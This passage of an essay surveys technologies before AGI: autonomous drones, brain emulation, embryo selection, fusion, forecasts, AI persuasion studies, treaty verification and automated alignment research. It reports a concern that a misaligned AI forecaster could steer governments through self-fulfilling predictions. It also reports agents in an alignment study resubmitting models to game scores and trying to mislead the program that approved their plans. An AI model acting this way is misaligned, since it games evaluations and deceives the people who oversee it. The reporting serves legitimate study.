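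During the war with Russia, Ukrainian production of small attack drones grew from improvised workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, according to Epoch AI. A pilot usually steers the drone by video, but some models are partly autonomous. The pilot picks a target and software guides the drone over the last stretch, so it can hit the target even if the enemy jams its radio link. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, but letting the drone choose among similar targets would mainly require changes to software.

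AI can influence attacks even when people approve each one. In 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is right, whoever adjusted the software had more influence over who was attacked than the officers who approved the targets.

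Autonomous weapons can also reduce the number of people needed to seize power. A coup has always required many soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. A force of 10,000 drones needs the cooperation of 10,000 people if each drone has its own pilot, but only 100 if one person can supervise 100 drones. A fully autonomous force might obey whoever held the right passwords, whether a general, a company that updates the software, an intruder or a misaligned AGI.

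Ground crews would still have to arm, charge and repair the drones, and they could refuse as well. Robots that could do this work would weaken that protection too. A government could keep some protection by requiring several officials to approve major orders, or by buying from suppliers that cannot control each other's weapons. It would have to do this before the weapons were in wide use, because a leader who commanded an obedient robot army would have little reason to accept new limits.

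Binder sees a slower danger in governments that no longer need their citizens. States have depended on people to pay taxes and fight, which has given people some power over their rulers. A state whose factories and army ran without people could resemble a country that lives on oil money and can ignore its population.

Automated production could also shift power between countries. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. But China already leads the United States in robotics. It installed about nine times as many industrial robots in 2025, and Chinese companies ship most of the world's humanoids. If China also had nine times as many working robots, the United States would need a lead in AGI of a little over three years to catch up, assuming that its stock doubled every year and China's did not grow. Davidson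 and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

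## Brain emulation, human enhancement, molecular manufacturing and fusion

Twenty years ago, many writers on AGI expected it to arrive in a world that also had uploaded minds, enhanced humans and factories that build with single molecules. Most forecasters now expect AGI to come before all three. Fusion is harder to place, because the first working plant could come decades before fusion supplies much of the world's energy. The table gives rough lead times, assuming generous funding but no help from AGI.

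| Technology | Slowest remaining step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a human brain | Learning how neurons behave and change, then scanning a whole brain | About 20 years |
| Implants that make healthy people more capable | Finding signals that improve thinking, then long safety trials | 10 years or more |
| Adults selected as embryos for intelligence | Growing up | About 25 years |
| Molecular manufacturing | Agreeing on what to build first | Unknown |
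| A fusion plant that supplies a grid | Making more electricity than the plant uses | 5–10 years |
| Fusion as a tenth of the world's energy | Building about a thousand large plants | 25 years or more |

### Scanning, modelling and simulating a brain

A brain emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour inside the brain as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

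*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divided brain emulation into three steps. Researchers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, translate the images into a model of its neurons and connections, and simulate the model on a computer, together with a body and surroundings. The paper's central hypothesis was that researchers could do this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence, as long as they knew what its parts are, how they connect and how each one responds to the others. In 2008 this looked like an advantage over AI, where researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

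The difficulty of brain emulation depends on how much detail an emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. Most experts at their 2007 workshop thought an emulation would have to model how each neuron fires, and perhaps also the electrical and chemical state of the parts of each cell. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg found that emulation tended to arrive earlier in simulated histories where a less detailed model was enough.

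Scanning has advanced a long way since then. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and an adult fruit fly with about 140,000. For mammals they have only fragments. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, and people have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. A human sample is about the same size, and a whole human brain is about 1.4 million times as large.

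Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Most of the effort goes into correcting errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images, which can take a person 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes an AI tool from Google that cuts this work about 80-fold, and a method of swelling the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. Schons now expects a first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, whereas a 2023 estimate put the checking alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Simply scaling up the mouse figure gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome.

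A connectome doesn't show how strongly or quickly each neuron responds. To set those values, researchers need recordings from living brains, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, they cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent full recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how well that will work.

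Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed. But the simulation did not copy any particular brain. The researchers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

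Emulation of even a fly's brain is far from complete. One model published in 2024 uses the full wiring diagram and reproduces feeding and grooming, but most of its neurons are switched off and it cannot fly or learn. In September 2026, after the release of a connectome for a male fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The virtual fly in one popular video had trained on a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

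"Digital twins" of brains can also sound closer to emulation than they are. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains, each divided into just 90 regions. Such models may help researchers study dementia, but they contain none of a person's memories.

### Emulation before or after AGI

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fruit fly or young fish could exist in three to eight years. On an optimistic schedule, a mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s, costing about a billion dollars, and a human emulation by the late 2040s, costing tens of billions. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. These first emulations would combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any one person's memories or personality. Even on the optimistic schedule, a human emulation would arrive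 barely before the late date for AGI, and an upload of a particular person would take longer. That fits the 0.5% chance that Metaculus forecasters give to uploading before AGI.

Earlier projects give reason to doubt the optimistic schedule. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, produced useful tools and data but found several of its goals harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025. More money could help, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Narrow AI will help most with tracing neurons. Schons doubts that it can speed up the whole process nearly as much, because people still have to prepare tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can work.

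AGI would face the same physical steps. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to emulate a human brain, and more realistically over a year. Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks. Scanning a brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Scanning destroys the brain, so a careful team would first test the whole process on mice in case the process was missing something important. The author wrote the piece with help from Anthropic's Claude, and many of the figures are rough calculations, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

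The largest uncertainty is how the brain changes over time. An emulation that left out these changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. To learn the rules that govern the changes, researchers would like to watch the same connections in a living brain for days, but the methods that can see those connections in enough detail destroy the tissue. They would have to infer the rules from neurons grown in dishes, which take months to mature, or from very detailed simulations of molecules.

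### Whether emulation first would be safer

Before language models, some researchers hoped that emulation would arrive first because an emulated human would already have human values. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares three kinds of AGI: de novo AGI, which programmers design from scratch; neuromorphic AGI, which uses some principles from the brain without copying any person's brain; and emulations of particular people.

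Eth and the philosopher Nick Bostrom agree that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous kind, because it would be as hard to understand as a brain but would lack the compassion a copied person might have. They disagree about emulation and de novo AGI. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that de novo AGI would eventually be the most powerful kind, so people would have to survive its arrival whatever came before, and developing emulations first would add a second dangerous transition. He also worried that brain research meant for emulation would produce neuromorphic AGI first.

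Eth replied that the first transition could make the second much safer. Psychologists know how to screen people for antisocial tendencies, and a single emulation would be no more able to take over the world than a single human. Society could choose thoughtful people to copy, and the copies could think faster than anyone else about how to build de novo AGI safely. Eth acknowledged that competition might prevent this. The economist Robin Hanson had described a future in which employers copy whichever emulations earn the most, and rival firms in that future might neglect safety.

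An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose de novo AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if ordinary humans build it and 10% if emulations help, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk of its own. The total risk with emulations first is

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

which is better than 20%. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the attempt produces neuromorphic AGI instead, with a 40% risk. The total becomes 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 14.5%, or about 22%, and the advantage disappears. Eth's conclusion therefore depends on speeding up emulation without speeding up neuromorphic AGI as much. Eth thought that nanoscale probes, which would record the chemistry inside living neurons, could do this because emulation needs that detail more than neuromorphic AGI does. Nobody has built such probes.

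The hardware requirements of emulation weaken Eth's case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation running at normal human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalent chips, mostly for their memory. At 20,000 chips per emulation, Meta's Prometheus data centre could run 38 emulations. Eth had relied on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think a thousand times faster than humans. The first emulations would be too few and too slow to contribute much, unless AGI were still many years away.

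### Implants and selected embryos

Current brain implants restore lost abilities. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which let them hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5% accuracy. An implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, lets people with paralysis control a computer and had 12 users by September 2025.

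A healthy person would gain little from these devices, since people already talk at about 150 words a minute. Some evidence suggests that implants could do more than replace lost speech or movement. In a 2018 study, eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains did about 35% better on a memory test when researchers stimulated their brains with patterns based on their own successful memories. The study was small and tested a narrow skill, and nobody knows which signals would improve reasoning. Inserting each new electrode also damages some brain tissue. Developers would have to solve both problems and then show that the implants stayed safe for years before many healthy people would accept brain surgery.

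Genetic selection is closer to practical use. Fertility clinics often produce several embryos for a couple, and a genetic test can estimate which of them would score highest on intelligence tests. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). The average gain from choosing the best of n embryos is

gain = σ × i(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the embryos' genetic potential and i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n lies above the average. Shulman and Bostrom took σ to be 7.5 IQ points.

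| Selection | i(n) | Maximum average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

These figures assume a perfect genetic test. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that selecting the best of ten embryos with the tests of the time would yield a gain of only about 2.5 IQ points. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect was offering couples gains of more than six points, though nobody can check the claim until the children are old enough to test.

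A small gain in average IQ can matter at the top of the range. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 2.5 points and left the spread unchanged, such people would be about 1.7 times as common among the selected children, and about nine times as common if it raised the average by 11.5 points. But fewer than 3% of births in the United States result from in vitro fertilisation, so the effect on a generation would be slight.

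The main obstacle to embryo selection affecting who develops AGI is the time children take to grow up. A child selected as an embryo early in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, the chance that it won't have arrived within 25 years is about 1% if the median wait is four years and 49% if the median wait is 24. Embryo selection could therefore affect who works on AGI only if AGI comes late, and even then mostly through children born in the next few years.

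Stronger methods would start later. Shulman and Bostrom also considered growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, so that a laboratory could run several generations of selection without waiting for each one to grow up. They put the maximum gain at 65 IQ points for five generations and 130 for ten, though extrapolation that far beyond any known human is very uncertain. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown in a dish but have not done the same with humans. If the method became safe in ten years, the first people to benefit would turn 25 in the early 2060s. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait, but thousands of genetic variants each affect intelligence very slightly, and nobody can safely make that many changes across billions of brain cells.

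Treatments that slow ageing would help people who are already adults, including experienced researchers. A 2009 study found that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even when treatment began in late middle age. No drug has been shown to lengthen the lives of healthy humans, partly because proving it takes so long. To show directly that a treatment lets 60-year-olds live to 110, doctors would have to follow them for 50 years. In practice they would have to rely on biological signs of ageing, and they would first need evidence that improving those signs lengthens life.

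### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed machines that build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Because a tiny arm moves only a tiny distance, it can repeat its movements extremely fast. Drexler imagined a machine of about a billion atoms that handled a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The doubling time T in the formula for robots would be about 17 minutes instead of a year or more. One machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Together they would weigh about a milligram, but after another eight hours of doubling they would weigh a tonne, if they had enough energy and raw material. Drexler later favoured a desktop factory with fixed machinery, which would be easier to control.

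The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work. He said that arms made of atoms would be too thick to fit together around a single reaction, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs did not need several arms around each atom, and that living cells already build with molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, joins small molecules into proteins in an exact order. Ribosomes show that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but they work in water with a limited set of ingredients, so they are weak evidence that machines could build hard materials such as diamond.

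In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that scientists could calculate the performance of such systems in theory but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiency the systems would achieve in practice. Nor could scientists reliably predict which line of research would lead to such systems. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to real devices.

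Laboratories have since demonstrated several parts of the idea separately. Physicists have moved individual atoms with the tip of a microscope since 1989, and can place single atoms in silicon to make electronic devices. Even at one atom a minute, though, assembling Drexler's billion-atom machine would take about 1,900 years. Chemists in Manchester reported in 2013 a synthetic molecule that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about a day and a half to add three amino acids, while a natural ribosome can add around 20 a second. In 2022 biologists used computers to design proteins that assemble themselves into an axle and a ring, but the axle had no motor to drive it.

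Molecular manufacturing is harder to date than brain emulation, for which forecasters can count the neurons left to map and extrapolate the cost of mapping each one. It has no comparable measure because researchers disagree about whether to start with proteins and work towards harder materials or start with microscope tips and make them faster. Either way, they need precise molecular tools to build the first ones. Narrow AI may shorten the search by designing proteins and predicting reactions, and some writers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect superintelligent AI to solve the problem quickly. But a superintelligent AI would still have to test its designs, and nobody knows how many rounds of experiments that would take.

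### Fusion power

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen. Researchers measure its performance by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laboratory that fires lasers at fuel pellets, became the first to exceed a Q of 1. By April 2025 it had reached a Q of about 4.

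A power plant needs a higher Q because it loses energy at both ends. Let h be the fraction of the plant's electricity that reaches the fuel as heat, and e the fraction of the resulting heat that the plant turns back into electricity. To produce at least as much electricity as it uses for heating, the plant needs

Q ≥ 1 / (h × e) − 1

If both fractions are 40%, Q must exceed about 5. The National Ignition Facility's lasers draw about 300 megajoules to deliver 2 megajoules, so with the same e it would need a Q of about 374. More efficient lasers would greatly reduce the Q required, but most leading projects confine the fuel with magnets instead. The table shows some of these projects' targets as of early 2026.

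| Project | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US) | First operation, then Q above 1 | 2027 |
| Helion's plant for Microsoft (US) | Electricity for the grid | 2028 |
| BEST (China) | Demonstrate electricity from fusion | Around 2030 |
| ARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, US) | 400 megawatts for the grid | Early 2030s |
| ITER (35 countries, in France) | Full operation with fusion fuel, but no electricity | 2039 |
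| STEP (UK) | Prototype power plant | 2040 |

Fusion developers have a long record of missing their target dates. ITER's managers once planned to start the machine in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. Heimer (2015), in *Prediction*, forecast that private companies would achieve a fusion breakthrough in 2016, but a government laboratory achieved the first Q above 1, in 2022. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the BBC in 2025 that fusion would be on the grid in eight to 15 years, according to MishTalk's *Energy Secretary Expects Fusion to Power the World in 8-15 Years*. His earliest date, 2033, is three years after the early date for AGI. If AGI comes in 2050, a few fusion plants will probably already be running.

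A few fusion plants would hardly change the world's energy supply. Nuclear fission provides only about 4% of the world's energy from roughly 440 reactors, more than 70 years after the first one supplied a grid. Fusion would need about a thousand one-gigawatt plants to provide 10% of present energy use. In August 2025, the median of 150 forecasts on Metaculus' *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* was 2080, with a 32% chance of a date after 2100. Developers can also run AGI on gas, fission, wind and solar power, so they don't need to wait for fusion.

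### What forecasters think AGI would still lack

Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. The probability that mind uploading will have happened by then is an upper limit on the probability that it happens before AGI, since the later date covers both periods. The same is true of a fusion industry or a life-extending drug, as long as people don't abandon it.

The table draws on two questions by Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024) and *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10%* (2024), and two by will_aldred, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) and *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024). A Dyson swarm is a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun.

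| Development by five years after AGI | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | People in the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical life extension is widely available | 35% (January 2025) | 65% (October 2025) | 88 |
| Fusion supplies over 10% of the world's energy | 12% (early 2025) | 20% (November 2025) | 66 |
| Mind uploading has happened | 1% (November 2025) | 4.5% (October 2026) | 85 |
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | Not available | 0.3% (November 2025) | 46 |

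About 1,900 people had forecast the date of AGI on the same site by October 2026. Far fewer people made these forecasts, so they can change a lot. The estimated chance of radical life extension nearly doubled in nine months, with no medical advance that would explain it, while the number of forecasters rose from 49 to 88. A 65% chance also requires AGI to shorten drug development dramatically, since an ordinary drug programme takes about ten years and only five are allowed.

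Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for economic growth in the five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, from 35 people. At that rate the world economy would double in about ten years, far more slowly than the robot economy that other forecasts expect to double every year. But Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) had a median answer of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, from 28 people, which is more than twice the present level. If AGI arrived in 2030, energy use would have to grow considerably faster than the economy for both medians to be right.

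Forecasters were even less certain how many digital people there would be if any existed. Their forecast, from 35 people, had a median of 375,000, and its middle half ranged from 659 digital people to 377 million. If these were brain emulations that each needed 20,000 H100 equivalents, running 375,000 of them would take 7.5 billion H100 equivalents, about 500 times the world's stock in January 2026.

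The low probabilities are more useful than the high ones because they leave more room for error. Even if the forecasts for a Dyson swarm and for uploading before AGI are ten times too low, the chances would still be only 3% and 5%. The life-extension forecast has moved by 30 percentage points, so it is weak evidence about whether people could slow ageing when AGI arrives.

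## AI tools for forecasting, persuasion, coordination and alignment research

Software tools can spread as soon as they work, whereas robots and fusion plants take years to build. AI can already estimate the chance of a war, argue with a voter, help a group write a joint statement and look for ways to make other AI systems behave better. By the time AGI arrives, such tools could make people much better at understanding it and agreeing on a response, or they could make people much easier to mislead.

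### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model with extra software that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, made by the start-up FutureSearch, for the chance that respiratory infections such as colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. The system produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040, but the low price already matters because human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

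On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

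Metaculus ran a stricter comparison on events between January and May 2026. It combined the forecasts of ten professionals, did the same for a team of leading bots, and scored both teams on the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

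The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous test of forecasting. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, such as records of share prices or armed conflicts. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AIs had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, so AIs that keep improving are being compared with an old human score. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in it because it sells human forecasts.

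Another problem with the market questions is that an AI could come close to the experts by copying the market price, which forecasters receive. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price.

A government preparing for AGI would want to know whether a policy would improve the outcome if AGI came soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why AIs that forecast well on ordinary questions may not do as well on questions like this. About a year ago, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Causal questions are harder still, because two events can go together without one causing the other. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AIs on a strategy game, since they can reload a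 saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Long-term forecasts take decades to check, and AI and human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, both gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures.

Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts alongside those of experts and Metaculus users. A human forecaster who works with Preseen suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that using forecasts well in decisions may now be harder than making them.

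### Forecasts that change what they predict

If people trust a forecast, they may act on it and change the outcome. Let g(p) be the chance that an event happens once forecasters have published a probability of p. The published forecast is accurate only if

p = g(p)

Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of success with funding and 1% without, and funders support it only if the forecast is at least 5%. Forecasts of 10% and 1% are then both accurate, because each brings about the conditions that make it true. Now suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if people ignore it and 1% if they take precautions, which they do only if the forecast is at least 5%. No forecast is then accurate, because any forecast of at least 5% prompts precautions that cut the risk to 1%, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 10%.

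A comment under Astral Codex Ten's article points to a mathematical result that rules out both problems if people respond weakly enough to the forecast. If any change in the forecast changes the event's chance by a smaller amount, exactly one forecast is accurate. This condition fails if people act only when the forecast is above a threshold.

Another commenter worried that a secretly misaligned forecaster could publish false predictions that steer governments in its favour. The research project shows that the forecaster might not need to lie, because it could choose whichever of the two accurate forecasts suited it and keep a perfect record. Outsiders could also plant false news for forecasters to find. Checking several sources protects against a single fake story, but much less against a campaign that plants many.

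### What AI can persuade people to do

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve at either task. AI forecasters have so far roughly matched the best humans, which fits the prediction, but AI has clearly outperformed humans at some kinds of persuasion.

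*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others, with 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

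The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
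| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised with the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI averaged 294 words per message and wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply in the time available. The advantage might be smaller in speech, where nobody can take in 300 words at once.

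Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Giving up part of £1 is a small sacrifice, so Kapoor and Narayanan could still be right about persuading people to act against their own interests.

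The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's advantage in raising donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. These results suggest that one conversation rarely changes a mind for long. But people talk to chatbots many times, and nobody knows whether the effects add up. If they did, seven conversations would leave a lasting change about as large as the immediate effect of one.

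The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would have to find people willing to have such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations with voters.

### Deliberation, negotiation and verification

Software for large group discussions has been in public use for years. Taiwan's government used one such program, Polis, in a 2015 debate about regulating Uber. Polis groups people by how they vote on each other's statements and shows where the groups agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in which a language model wrote statements for small groups to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less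 divided afterwards. The participants were volunteers discussing policy, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Evidence on AI negotiation comes mostly from artificial settings. In 2022 Meta's AI Cicero joined an online league for Diplomacy, a board game that depends on private deals, and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. The rules of Diplomacy set each player's goal, whereas real governments often disagree internally about their goals.

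*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, proposes that AI could help rival states find shared interests, work out agreements too detailed for unaided negotiators, and design ways to verify them. Drexler expects uncertainty about who would win an AI arms race to push states towards such deals. The proposal is untested, and he concedes that recognising a shared interest does not guarantee cooperation.

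An agreement to limit AI development would need checks on where chips are and what they are doing. The methods vary greatly in readiness.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and building permits | Where large data centres are | In use by researchers |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a data centre holds | Familiar from nuclear arms control, but not yet part of any AI treaty |
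| Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server | Roughly where the chip is | Software exists, without an international system to run it |
| Repeating samples of the recorded computation | What the chips have been doing | Research proposal |

Timing works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. Repeating a random sample of the recorded segments can reveal false ones. If 1% are false and inspectors repeat 300, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that inspectors can recognise a false segment and that the records cover every chip, so sampling would fail if there were a hidden data centre.

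If AGI arrives in four years, negotiators could probably rely on satellites and inspectors, but they would have a tested way to check what chips are computing only if research sped up a lot. Politics may be a greater obstacle. Astral Codex Ten asked AI forecasters for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI that included cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%.

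### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deceiving users, flattering them by agreeing with their mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

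For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of past research and the other agents' results, propose a method, and train a small model with it for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Each trained model then took three to five tests of the failure, and its score on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

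(score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80%, for example, counted as one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on each test, so a method scored zero if there was even one test on which it brought no improvement. The evaluators also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The top methods beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favoured the AI, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the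 AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were still cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit.

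A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

The most important alignment problems may also lack reliable tests, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even well-intentioned AI could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, so developers would wrongly believe that the next system was safe. More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If each of five independent reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time.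 If they share a blind spot, the figure stays at 30%. By the early date for AGI, automated research could therefore have fixed many known faults without showing whether a new system can be trusted.

### Looking inside models and reading their reasoning

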